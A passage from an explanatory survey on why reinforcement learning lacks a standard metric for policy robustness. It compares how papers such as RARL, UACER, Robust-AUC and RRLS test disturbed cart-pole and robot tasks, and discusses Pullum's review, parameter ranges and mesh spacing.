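# The lack of a standard metric for policy robustness in reinforcement learning

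## What robust reinforcement learning is and what a robustness score must capture

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce programs that keep working when conditions differ from those they trained in, for instance when a robot carries a heavier load than its simulator assumed. Researchers have worked on the problem in earnest since the mid-2000s and have developed many methods, but they have not agreed on how to score the results. Two papers can both report a "more robust" program in different senses of the term, because the researchers disturbed different parts of the system or used different rules to reduce the outcomes to a single number.

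### A pole on a cart

The cart-pole is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged to the top of a simulated cart, and a program, called the agent, has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart along a track. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) uses a common version. At every step, the agent reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each step with the pole still up earns one point. The episode ends when the pole tips too far or after 500 steps, so a perfect score is 500.

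An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, in practice usually a neural network. A policy's return is the total reward it collects in one episode. Both are defined within a mathematical model called a Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines this model by its possible states, its possible actions, the reward for each step, the probability of starting in each state, and the transition probabilities, which give the probability of each next state for a given current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

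Lengthening the pole changes the transition probabilities. The same push tips the pole at a different rate, so a policy that has learned the timing of one pole can mistime another. Ghosh and colleagues trained policies at one length and tested them, without further training, at lengths from a quarter to twice the original. The best of three ordinary methods had average scores between about 330 and 480, depending on the length, while their own method, designed for robustness, stayed near 500 at every length.

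Other papers report steeper drops in performance. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ordinary policy did well in training but failed at pole lengths it had not seen there. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that policies transfer less well as the difference between training and test pole lengths grows. In *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a standard cart-pole policy succeeded in every trial without disturbance and in none once the disturbance passed level three on the paper's scale. A policy trained for robustness still succeeded about half the time at the worst level.

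The natural way to show such results is a graph of return against pole length, made by testing the finished policy at each length. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, call this the parameter-return curve. If a policy fails away from its training length, its return is high around that length and drops where the pole starts to fall. A more robust policy keeps a steady return over a wider range of lengths, though that return is sometimes lower.

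How sharply a policy's return falls as conditions move away from those in training depends on the task as well as the policy. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with a pole length of 1.0, tested them at lengths from 0.3 to 3.0, and recorded the return that nine in ten episodes exceeded at each length. Averaged over that range, this return was 981 out of 1,000 for an ordinary policy that only had to keep an upright pole balanced, and 393 for one that first had to swing the pole up from hanging.

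If one policy's curve lies above another's along its whole length, any sensible score will rank it higher, but scores can disagree when the curves cross. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a clear example, in which a simulated rover has to cross a grid and risks a costly failure whenever it moves towards the goal. The policies were trained at a failure chance of 0.5 per cent and tested at higher ones. A policy trained for the worst case learned to keep away from the goal and never reached it, even at the training setting. It never failed either, so its return hardly changed. A less cautious policy did well at the training setting but fell below the cautious one once the failure chance passed 20 per cent. A robustness score shouldn't reward flatness alone, because a policy that avoids its task can be perfectly stable. It has to weigh how high the curve is against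 how far it falls.

### The max-min objective

The nominal environment is the undisturbed one, usually the one in which the policy was trained. It may be a simulator or, as *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) describes it, a factory-set approximation of the real system. The uncertainty set is the set of all environments that a policy has to cope with. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example for the cart-pole, in which the set contains every environment with a pole mass from 0.05 to 0.2 and a pole length from 0.25 to 0.75.

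The usual formal aim is to find the policy with the best worst case. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, credit the framework to two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;V(\pi,P)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Let $r_t$ be the agent's reward at step $t$. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards more, so the sum $r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots$ is the discounted return. (Tests often use the undiscounted sum instead, as in the 500-step cart-pole.) The expected return $V(\pi,P)$ is the average of that sum over random outcomes when policy $\pi$ acts in an environment with transition probabilities $P$. The minimum is the policy's lowest expected return across all environments $P$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and the maximum selects the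 policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Grand-Clément describes robust reinforcement learning as a game. One player commits to a policy, and a second player, the adversary or "Nature", picks the environment in which that policy performs worst. In this version, the adversary picks once, before the episode begins. Zouitine and colleagues also describe a version in which it picks again at every step, after seeing the state and the action.

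The formula defines robustness exactly, but an evaluator who uses it faces two problems. First, someone has to choose $\mathcal{P}$, and a policy that is optimal for one set may perform poorly on a wider one. Second, no one can test every environment in a continuous range. Suppose an evaluator tests twenty pole lengths and takes the lowest average return as the worst-case score. Apart from sampling error, this score can overestimate the policy's true worst-case return but not underestimate it, because the policy may do worse at an untested length.

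Not everyone accepts the worst case as the aim. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) collects definitions that range from handling input disturbances and modelling errors to reducing a policy's sensitivity to unknown transition probabilities. Its own definition requires a method to "cope with" all the relevant sources of uncertainty and doesn't mention a minimum. Domain randomisation, a popular technique, trains a policy on environments drawn at random from a range and aims for good average performance over that range.

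### Where a disturbance can enter

Pole length belongs to the dynamics, and the formula above, as written, covers only changes of that kind. Disturbances can also enter elsewhere in the loop between agent and environment. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust methods with its own test suite, sort them by point of entry. On the cart-pole the main ones would look like this:

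- Observation: a faulty sensor reports the pole's angle a few degrees off. The pole moves as before, but the policy acts on a wrong reading.
- Action: the motor does not deliver the push that the policy chose. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study two forms of this. Either a hostile action replaces the chosen one with some fixed probability, or an adversary adds something to the chosen action.
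- Reward: the signal that tells the agent how well it is doing is noisy or biased.
- Dynamics: the pole is longer, the cart is heavier, or a gust of wind hits.
- Timing: the push reaches the cart a step late.

Chen and colleagues have a sixth category for changes in the scene or the task itself, such as a moved goal or different lighting. The groupings are partly subjective. For example, *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), an earlier benchmark, counts a corrupted reward as an observation error.

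A trained policy normally chooses actions from the state without consulting its rewards. Unlike other disturbances, corrupting rewards at test time therefore changes the policy's measured score but not its behaviour. For this reason, Chen and colleagues corrupt rewards during training and then test the resulting policy in the undisturbed environment. This is a reasonable experiment, but it measures how well a training method tolerates bad feedback, not how a fixed policy behaves under change.

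Chen and colleagues note that a policy robust to disturbances at one point of entry may not be robust to those at another. For example, a policy that can balance a long pole may still fail when a sensor is noisy. So a policy has a separate parameter-return curve for each disturbance, and an overall score has to combine them.

### Robustness, adaptation and reliability

Robustness is easily confused with adaptation, the ability to keep learning after the environment changes. Zhang and colleagues describe robust reinforcement learning as the search for a single policy that works across disturbed environments without changing its parameters, while adaptive methods let the parameters change. Zouitine and colleagues also use "robustness" only for performance "without further training", and give the example of an aircraft controller that should handle varied atmospheric conditions without retraining.

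The 2019 Bayesian paper reports both kinds of test on the cart-pole. In the first, agents trained at a pole length of 0.75 were tested at other lengths, which measures robustness. The second measures recovery, because the length changed from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. The paper's new method regained its full return after the change, but the older robust method never did. A policy could do well on this second test even if it failed completely when the pole first lengthened.

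Some papers use "robustness" even more loosely. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) halved or doubled gravity, cart mass or pole mass, one at a time, and trained from scratch in each of the six altered cart-pole environments. It calls the outcome robustness to environment modifications. The experiment shows that the training algorithm works in several environments without new tuning, but it did not test any policy in an environment that policy had not trained in.

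Memory makes the distinction between robust and adaptive policies slightly less clear. Grand-Clément gives an example with two actions, one of which leads to a reward and the other to nothing, after which the agent returns to the start. The two possible environments differ only in which action is rewarded. In the worst case, a policy that uses only the current state can do no better than toss a coin every time. A policy that also uses the first outcome can toss a coin once and then always take the rewarded action. With a discount of 0.9, his formulas give worst-case returns of about 2.4 for the first policy and 4.3 for the second. The second policy appears to adapt, but its rule never changes, so it counts as robust by Zhang and colleagues' criterion. A score based only on returns would include the second policy's advantage without showing where it came from.

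Reliability, the other related concept, concerns variation between training runs. Training starts from random numbers fixed by a seed, so the same method yields different policies with different seeds. Suppose that four of five seeds produce policies that balance the pole at every length, and the fifth produces one that drops it even at the nominal length. The method is unreliable even though four of its policies are robust. The way results are reported can hide this difference. Ghosh and colleagues used three seeds with 20 test episodes each and computed confidence intervals across seeds and episodes together, so a wide interval could come from one bad policy or from three whose results vary between episodes. On their robot tasks, Chen and colleagues average the episodes within each seed first and then report the spread across five seeds, which keeps variation between seeds separate from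 variation between episodes.

### What a standard would have to fix

An invented example shows how much room is left once everyone agrees to test a fixed policy. Two cart-pole policies have these average returns at four pole lengths, given as multiples of the nominal length:

| | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 500 | 500 | 500 | 150 | 412.5 | 150 |
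| Policy B | 380 | 380 | 380 | 380 | 380 | 380 |

Policy A has the higher mean return, but policy B's lowest return is higher than A's. If the longest pole is removed from the test, A does better on both measures. A standard would therefore have to specify which disturbances to test, over what range and at which points. Some settings are uninformative because no policy can do anything in them, such as the push of zero force at the lower end of Ghosh and colleagues' test grid.

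A standard robustness score would also have to specify the statistic that reduces the returns to a single number, because that choice can change how robust a policy appears. In the 2024 policy-gradient experiment, the standard policy's success rate reached zero only beyond level three, but its lowest result had already fallen from 10,000 to 352 at the first disturbed level.

When an adversary chooses the disturbance, a standard needs to state how strong the adversary is. That strength depends mainly on the attack budget, which is the largest change the adversary may make to what the policy observes or does. A claim that a policy is robust to attack means little without this budget, because most pole-balancing policies will keep working if the adversary can change the reported angle only very slightly, but none will if it can report any angle.

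The last item is the scale for comparing tasks. Raw returns are hard to compare between papers even on the cart-pole. The 2019 paper stops an episode after 200 steps, Ghosh and colleagues after 500, and Zhang and colleagues after 1,000, so a return of 200 is perfect in the first and poor in the last. The gap is wider across tasks. Chen and colleagues take a return of about 3,200 as expert level for a simulated one-legged hopper and about 12,100 for a running two-legged "cheetah", so a plain average over the two would mostly reflect the cheetah. They rescale each return between two reference values before averaging, which helps, but someone must choose the reference values.

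A benchmark is a common set of tasks, disturbances and code, while a metric is the rule that turns the resulting returns into a score. Sharing a benchmark therefore doesn't settle how to score robustness. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on an existing public benchmark but still called "the lack of a standard metric to evaluate policy robustness" a severe problem, and they defined their own metric, Robust-AUC, based on the area under the parameter-return curve. A shared metric also needs shared test conditions. If two groups report Robust-AUC over different ranges of pole length, their scores can't be compared.

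## How papers have measured robustness, and why no shared standard formed

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, called for measurements that other researchers could reuse, because most existing tests covered only one kind of attack. In July 2022, Zhang and colleagues complained that the field still had no standard metric. Pullum (2022), in *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience*, reviewed 248 papers and concluded that researchers still had to define what they were measuring. The gap now matters for regulation too. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), who study software for managing congestion on power grids, point out that the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk sectors but lacks detailed methods for assessing them.

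Behzadan and Hsu, Zhang and colleagues, and Tjhay and colleagues all complained about the lack of a standard and responded by proposing metrics of their own, which added to the number in use.

### How seven papers scored their results

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, which trains two policies in turns. The protagonist controls a simulated robot. The adversary applies limited forces to the robot, for example to the foot of a one-legged hopper, and receives the negative of the protagonist's reward. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different seeds and compared them with policies from an ordinary training method.

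"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" used three kinds of test. The first sorted the policies by their return in the undisturbed environment and plotted the return at each percentile, which shows how much the outcome depends on the seed. The second froze each policy, trained a new adversary against it and drew the same plot. The third changed the robot's mass, its friction or both, and plotted the mean return at each value. The paper's method, RARL, beat ordinary training in most of these tests.

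Eight years later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, used a similar set of tests. Their method builds on adversarial training. It uses five networks, instead of the usual two, to estimate how good each action is, and combines the estimates to make training steadier. Wu and colleagues report three measures:

- Robustness during training: after every five rounds, they switch the adversary off, test the current policy over a preset range of physical parameters such as mass and friction, and average all the returns.
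- Stability: they take the percentage by which this average falls from one test to the next, and average those falls over the whole of training.
- Final adversarial performance: they freeze the finished policy, train a new adversary against it and record the return.

These measures can rank the same methods differently. On a task where a two-legged "cheetah" has to run, UACER had the highest return against a new adversary, 313, and the next best method had 293. The standard errors were 30 and 42, so this lead is weak evidence. But UACER's average fall during training was 7.7 per cent, worse than four of the five methods it was compared with. On the other three tasks, UACER came first on both measures, and some of the gaps were large. On the hopper, its return against a new adversary was 97, and no other method got above 16.

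The table lists these two papers with five others. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* is the main early work on adversaries that change what a policy observes but not the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* is a later method in the RARL tradition. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared existing methods on the cart-pole, using a public simulator package with built-in disturbances.

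| Paper | What changed in the test | Range | Statistic | Training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues, 2017 | Forces from a new adversary; mass; friction | Shown on the axes of the graphs | Percentiles of return over policies; mean return at each mass and friction | 50 |
| *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) | Observations | Several attack budgets in some settings | Reward | At least 15 |
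| Glossop, 2022 | Outside forces; actions; observations | Tuned by hand for each disturbance, up to the point of failure | Mean return per step over 25 runs | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Four physical parameters per task, one at a time | Listed for each parameter | Robust-AUC, computed from the return that nine in ten episodes exceeded | 5 |
| *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) | Mass and friction together; a worst-case adversary | A grid of masses and frictions | Mean normalised return | 10 |
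| Ghosh and colleagues, 2025 | Pole length; push force | A quarter to twice the nominal pole length | Mean return with a confidence interval | 3 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Parameters such as mass and friction; forces from a new adversary | Preset for each task | Mean return over the whole range; mean return against the adversary | 5 |

Practice has converged in one respect. Papers that train with an adversary tend to run the two tests that Pinto and colleagues ran in 2017: a sweep over mass and friction, and an attack on the frozen policy. Wu and colleagues run both, as does the 2023 herding paper. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also includes an attack on the frozen policy, with the adversary trained for a fixed 200 episodes.

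No two rows of the table have the same disturbance, range and statistic, so their results can't be compared directly. For example, in 2017 the best RARL policy for the hopper had an average return of 3,590 in an undisturbed environment. In tests by Wu and colleagues, RARL's return on a hopper was 14 against a new adversary. The two papers also used different versions of the hopper task with different rewards, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap is due to the adversary.

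The papers also used different numbers of seeds. Pinto and colleagues used 50, and the two papers from 2025 used three and five.

### One word for several properties

The simplest explanation for the missing standard is that researchers use "robust" to mean different things. The best evidence for this is in Pullum's review. She searched three databases for work on reinforcement learning that mentioned stability, robustness or resilience together with words such as "metric" or "score", and narrowed the 16,015 results down to 248 papers from 2002 to 2020. Of these, 169 were about robustness, 76 about stability and three about resilience.

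She found "little agreement" on what "stability", "robustness" and "resilience" meant, and named nine papers that use the first two interchangeably. She defines stability as a property of the learning algorithm, where a small change in the training data should lead to a similar model. She defines robustness as a property of the finished model, which should work under unusual conditions as well as ordinary ones. Researchers often used "resilience" to mean the same as robustness, but mostly for systems already in production that had to handle new data.

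About 40 per cent of the robustness papers in the review used what Pullum calls internal measures, such as the average reward over time or the number of episodes before learning settles. These describe training rather than the finished policy, so they give some indication of the method's reliability but little of how a trained policy copes with a longer pole. Thirty-five of the papers with numerical measures never stated what their system was supposed to withstand, and neither did more than half of the papers that relied on mathematical proofs.

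A single paper can mix different meanings of robustness. Pinto and colleagues conclude that RARL is robust to training initialisations, to changes between training and test conditions, and to disturbances in the test environment. The first is reliability across seeds, which is why they present percentile plots for the undisturbed environment as evidence of robustness. Other researchers have tried to keep the meanings separate. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns that some papers use "robust reinforcement learning" to refer to changes in the environment's dynamics, and that this "should not be confused" with its own subject, false observations.

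"Resilience" is used even less consistently. Tjhay and colleagues use it to mean recovery after a disruption. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), on language models that carry out physical tasks, uses it for two measures, one of recovery and one of "stability", meaning how much a system's behaviour changes when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. Behzadan and Hsu define resilience as the smallest number of attacks that will cause the largest possible loss of return, and robustness as the largest loss that an adversary can cause with a limited number of attacks.

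Behzadan and Hsu's experiment shows how much a comparison of policies can depend on the definition of robustness. They trained cart-pole policies with three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO2) and let an adversary choose when to force each policy into its worst action. By their resilience measure, the three policies were fairly close. To make a policy lose nearly all of its 500 points, the adversary needed about seven forced actions per episode for DQN, eight for PPO2 and nine for A2C. The differences were much larger when the adversary was limited to five forced actions. DQN then lost about 460 points, PPO2 about 270 and A2C about 220. The order is the same on both measures, but a reader who saw only the first would probably think that the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. The second measure is also easy to misread because it measures loss, so a high "robustness" value means a fragile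 policy.

Measures also vary by field of application. Pullum counted 53 domains, from robotics to sheep herding, and more than half of them appeared in only one paper. Researchers tend to use whatever their domain already measures, such as routing delays in a network or blood glucose in a patient. Even in robotics, the natural measure is sometimes a success rate rather than return. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) reports how often a robot arm picks up and places a block while a second arm interferes.

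All this accounts for the table's row on observations, since tolerating false readings is a different property from tolerating a heavier body. But five of the seven papers changed the physics of a simulated robot or cart and used "robust" in roughly the same sense, and they still used different ranges and statistics.

### Pullum's decision tree

Pullum's practical answer to the confusion is a decision tree for choosing a metric. The user makes five choices in order:

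1. the behaviour of interest (stability, robustness or resilience);
2. the domain, such as robotics or power systems;
3. the objective, meaning the event or change that the system has to withstand;
4. the type of approach, which may be external (the system's performance), internal (its training) or theoretical;
5. a metric from those that the reviewed papers used in such cases.

Pullum's example is a control system whose operating conditions are likely to change. The user selects robustness, then general control, then changes in the operational environment. The only external metric under that heading is "blood glucose response", which comes from a medical paper and is useless for most other controllers. Pullum instead recommends using one or all of the theoretical options. One is Lyapunov theory, a set of methods from control engineering for proving that a system will return to a steady state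 after a disturbance. Others are the size of the region from which the system can recover and guaranteed bounds on its error.

The tree is useful because it makes people state what their system should be robust to, which many of the reviewed papers failed to do. But it is a weak basis for a standard because it catalogues what researchers have done, including their odd choices, and gives no way to rank the metrics within a branch. Two groups with the same controller could both follow it correctly and report numbers that can't be compared. It also reflects only papers found by October 2020, before most of the work in the table.

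### Training objectives and training conditions

Researchers might also score their methods differently because the methods have different goals. A method should look best on the measure it was built to improve, whether that is worst-case or average performance.

The table only partly supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues fit it, since their objective is the worst case and they compute Robust-AUC from a low quantile of the returns. They consider that a more reasonable test of robustness than the common metrics. But Pinto and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, train for the worst case, with an adversary that does as much harm as it can, and still report the mean return when they vary mass and friction. UACER's main learning curves are averages over the whole range, so a policy could improve its score while getting worse at the most difficult setting.

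The objective seems to have more influence on the choice of disturbance. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that RARL does better against a new adversary because it trained against similar ones. In the robot-arm paper, the robust policy succeeded about 50 per cent of the time against a trained adversarial arm, and the ordinary policy about 30 per cent. When the second arm moved at random, which was a less familiar disturbance, the two policies performed about equally well, so that test alone would have shown no benefit from adversarial training.

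A related explanation is that methods differ in their training environments. Some train only in the nominal environment, while others, such as domain randomisation, train on many environments from the range used in the test. The same score therefore measures performance in unfamiliar conditions for the first group, but mostly performance in conditions like those of training for the second. Zhang and colleagues stress that their policies are not exposed to changed parameters before the test. They consider this an advantage because their method needs only one simulated environment, while domain randomisation needs many different ones.

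This makes the two groups hard to compare, but it can't explain most of the disagreement in the table. Pinto and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues, and the 2023 herding paper all used the same basic design, training at a single setting of the physical parameters and testing at others, but they scored robustness in four different ways.

Training with disturbances doesn't always help, either. Glossop trained policies with different levels of random noise and tested each at every level. Policies trained without noise generally did best, even in noisy tests, and up to a million extra training steps did not change this. The result comes from one task and two training methods, so it may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that a standard would need to record the training conditions with the score, since their effect is hard to guess.

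### Tools and the cost of testing

In 2017, anyone who wanted to test robustness had to build part of the test. Pinto and colleagues made adversarial versions of the standard tasks in OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning environments. They chose where the adversary could push each robot and which masses and friction values to try. Another group starting from the same tasks could easily have made other choices.

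Better tools appeared within a few years. Zhang and colleagues used the Real-World Reinforcement Learning benchmark, which lets researchers change physical parameters such as pole length or joint damping. Glossop's simulator package can disturb observations and actions and apply outside forces, in patterns that include random noise, sudden steps and repeating waves. Results still didn't become comparable, which suggests that a lack of tools wasn't the main problem. Glossop had to tune the size of each disturbance by hand, from levels that every method could handle to levels at which they failed.

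The computation needed for testing is a more lasting obstacle. Zhang and colleagues tested each method at 20 values of each parameter, with 100 episodes per value. With four parameters per task, six tasks and six methods, that makes 288,000 test episodes. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so the tests could take up to 288 million simulated steps, compared with about 180 million for training all the policies. A test step takes less computation than a training step, because the policy isn't learning. These tests varied only one parameter at a time. A full grid over four parameters, at 20 values each, would have 160,000 settings for every task.

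No group can be thorough in every respect, and the table suggests that each cut back in a different place. Pinto and colleagues used many seeds, training 50 policies per task. Zhang and colleagues used five seeds but tested many parameter values. Wu and colleagues also used five, but they repeated their sweep 40 times during each training run and trained new adversaries at the end. All three are sensible ways to use limited computing, and each yields a different kind of evidence. A standard that required all three would deter many research groups.

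The effort required can't fully explain why no shared standard formed. Papers often don't state the range of a test or report the lowest return next to the mean, even though doing so takes almost no extra work.

### Authors who set their own tests

In most of these papers, the people who invented a method also chose the tasks, disturbances, ranges and comparison methods used to test it. Such choices can give a misleading impression without any dishonesty. Pinto and colleagues, for example, say they left the swimming robot out of their mass and friction tests because such changes hardly affected its policy. That is reasonable if the aim is to find differences between methods, but it removes a task on which ordinary training was already robust, so the remaining tasks make robustness look like a more general problem than it was.

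UACER similarly leaves SAC, which trains without an adversary, out of its final adversarial test. Wu and colleagues include SAC when they vary physical parameters, but exclude it from this test on the grounds that it has no adversarial components. However, the test only requires a frozen policy for a new adversary to attack, which SAC can provide. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues ran this test on policies trained without an adversary. Without SAC, UACER's results show which adversarial method withstands attack best, but not whether adversarial training helped.

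A comparison by Glossop, who had no method of her own to promote, gives an idea of how much this might matter. She tested two ordinary methods, PPO and SAC, against RARL and a successor, RAP, which trains against a population of adversaries. PPO was the most robust overall. RARL was best when random noise affected the actions, but on most other disturbances neither RARL nor RAP had a clear advantage over ordinary training.

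Glossop's result doesn't refute the 2017 paper. Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with an older ordinary method, TRPO, and got their clearest gains on walking and hopping robots, while Glossop used only the cart-pole and always started it from the same position. As she points out, her score is also flawed because it divides the return by the number of steps. An episode ends when the pole falls, so a policy that failed quickly could score higher than one that kept the pole up longer. This raised SAC's score at some of the larger disturbances. Still, the contrast between the two papers suggests that the ranking of ordinary and robust methods depends heavily on who designs the test.

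Researchers' freedom to design their own tests is the explanation that best fits the table. It applies to every row, and better tools have not removed it. It also explains why practice has converged within groups of related papers but not across the field. Researchers have to show that a new method beats its closest rivals, and the easiest way is to copy the rivals' set-up. Wu and colleagues took their environments, training settings and final adversarial test from QARL, a 2024 method they built on and wanted to outperform, so the comparison between UACER and QARL is fairly clean. Ghosh and colleagues, working in the same year with different rivals, had no such reason to adopt QARL's tests.

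## Choosing the disturbances and their range

To test a trained policy, evaluators have to decide which quantity to disturb, how far and at which values. They must also decide whether to disturb several quantities at once, whether to keep them constant during an episode, and whether to include the disturbances in training. Two sources give enough detail to follow most of these decisions. Zhang and colleagues list four physical parameters for each of their tasks, with ranges and nominal values. Zouitine and colleagues do the same for RRLS, their benchmark of six simulated robot tasks with ready-made uncertainty sets.

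### Which quantity to change

Even among changes to the physics, the choice of parameter can decide which method looks robust. Zhang and colleagues compared six training methods on a simulated four-legged running robot. When they changed the ground friction, ordinary training came first, with a Robust-AUC of 654 out of 1,000. When they changed the joint damping, ordinary training came fifth with 367, while the best method scored 692. Its lead on friction was small compared with the uncertainty, but testing only friction would not have revealed its weakness on damping.

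The RRLS code lets users change 13 body-part masses on its four-legged "ant". The default three-parameter set changes the masses of the torso and the two front legs. The other default sets of this kind contain only masses and, for some robots, friction, so they don't cover sensor errors, weak motors or delays.

RRLS also has sets of outside forces, based on those in the 2017 RARL paper. These push chosen parts of the body with a force between −3 and 3 in each direction. The limits are the same for every robot, although the ant's torso has a mass of 0.33 and the humanoid's has a mass of 8.32. A push that knocks the ant over might therefore hardly move the humanoid.

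### How far to change it

The printed ranges vary widely in width and in where the nominal value falls:

| Task and parameter | Source | Range | Nominal value | Range in multiples of nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole length | Zhang and colleagues | 0.3 to 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 3 |
| Cart-pole, pole mass | Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 to 10 | 0.1 | 1 to 100 |
| Cart-pole, joint damping | Zhang and colleagues | 0.000002 to 0.2 | 0.000002 | 1 to 100,000 |
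| Ant, front left leg mass | Zouitine and colleagues | 0.01 to 3.0 | 0.04 | 0.25 to 75 |
| Cheetah, torso mass | Zouitine and colleagues | 0.1 to 7.0 | 6.36 | 0.016 to 1.1 |
| Hopper, torso mass | Zouitine and colleagues | 0.1 to 3.0 | 3.53 | 0.03 to 0.85 |

Few of these ranges are balanced around the nominal value. The cheetah's torso can be over 60 times lighter than normal but only 10 per cent heavier. The cart-pole's nominal joint damping is at the bottom of its range, so the test covers only increases.

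The hopper's range excludes its nominal value, and this is not a misprint. RRLS took its mass and friction sets from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022), whose appendix states that two hopper sets exclude the original value. SuReLI, the research team that publishes the RRLS code, also refers users to that paper for the sets. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) gives the same range and reference value.

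As a result, every hopper in these tests has a torso at least 15 per cent lighter than standard. A policy could score well on them and still let the robot fall when it carries a load, or even in the undisturbed environment.

A small change to a range can greatly affect how two methods compare. Tanabe and colleagues compared domain randomisation with their own method, M2TD3, which searches for the most harmful parameter values while the policy learns. They used wide and narrow ranges of friction, training and testing on the same range each time. With friction from 0.1 to 4.0, the two methods had almost equal worst-case scores on the cheetah task, 3,140 for M2TD3 and 3,190 for domain randomisation. When the upper limit was 3.0, domain randomisation scored 6,760 and M2TD3 scored 5,270.

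On the hopper, lowering the upper limit from 3.0 to 2.0 raised M2TD3's worst-case score from 621 to 2,880 and domain randomisation's from 528 to 3,420. Domain randomisation therefore overtook M2TD3, though the standard errors were large enough that neither lead is certain. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when returns vary little over a range, training for a good average also produces a good worst case, and is easier than max-min optimisation.

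For the cheetah's one-parameter set, RRLS gives a friction range of 0.1 to 3.0, while the original has 0.1 to 4.0. Someone comparing worst-case scores from the two sources could easily mistake the effect of the different ranges for an improvement in the method.

### Spacing and meshes

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 values of each parameter. If the joint damping values were evenly spaced, the first was the nominal 0.000002 and the second was about 0.0105, over 5,000 times as high. A test with that spacing can't distinguish a policy that fails at ten times the nominal damping from one that works up to 5,000 times.

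Logarithmic spacing makes each value a fixed multiple of the one before, here about 1.8. The second value would then be 0.0000037, and 15 of the 20 would be below 0.0105.

The phrase "uniformly sample 20 perturbed values" in the paper's appendix could mean an even grid or random draws with every part of the range equally likely. Random draws would almost certainly leave the same gap, because the chance that even one of the 20 would fall within ten times the nominal damping is about 1 in 550. They would also make the test harder to repeat, because another group would need the same draws.

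Logarithmic spacing suits a parameter whose order of magnitude is uncertain, while even spacing gives more detail about strongly damped joints. The choice of spacing matters even for pole length, which varies only tenfold. Of 20 evenly spaced lengths, 5 are shorter than nominal and 15 are longer, whereas logarithmic spacing gives 10 of each. Logarithmic spacing therefore doubles the weight of the shorter poles in a plain mean over the tested lengths.

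When several parameters vary, the usual choice is a mesh, which tests every combination of chosen values. RRLS uses a uniform mesh, with evenly spaced values for each parameter. The default test sets from SuReLI have ten values per parameter, giving 10 environments for one parameter, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. Users can choose a different number.

The number of episodes needed grows quickly with the number of parameters. With three parameters, five episodes per environment and ten training seeds, evaluating one method on one task takes 50,000 episodes. Each episode can last up to 1,000 steps, so the evaluation can take up to 50 million simulated steps, as many as Zouitine and colleagues used to train the ten policies. A fourth parameter would raise the total to 500,000 episodes. Tanabe and colleagues used the same number of mesh points but ran 30 episodes at each, which gives steadier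 averages but takes six times as many episodes.

Even a mesh of 1,000 points can miss the worst combination of parameter values. If a policy's return falls steadily towards one end of each range, a mesh that includes the ends will find the lowest return, but isolated failures are harder to catch. Suppose a policy fails only in a block that covers a twentieth of the range of each of three parameters. If the block is equally likely to be anywhere, a mesh with ten values per parameter will miss it more than nine times out of ten.

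Tanabe and colleagues were concerned about a similar problem in training, where a search for the worst setting can stop at one that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. Their method, M2TD3, therefore keeps five candidates for the worst setting. On a pole-balancing task, its worst-case score was 822 with five candidates and 577 with one, although both standard errors were above 100.

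One check that takes little compute is to repeat part of the test with every point in the mesh shifted by half a step. If the lowest return changes much, the mesh is too coarse. Another option is to have an adversary search for bad settings.

### Changing several parameters together

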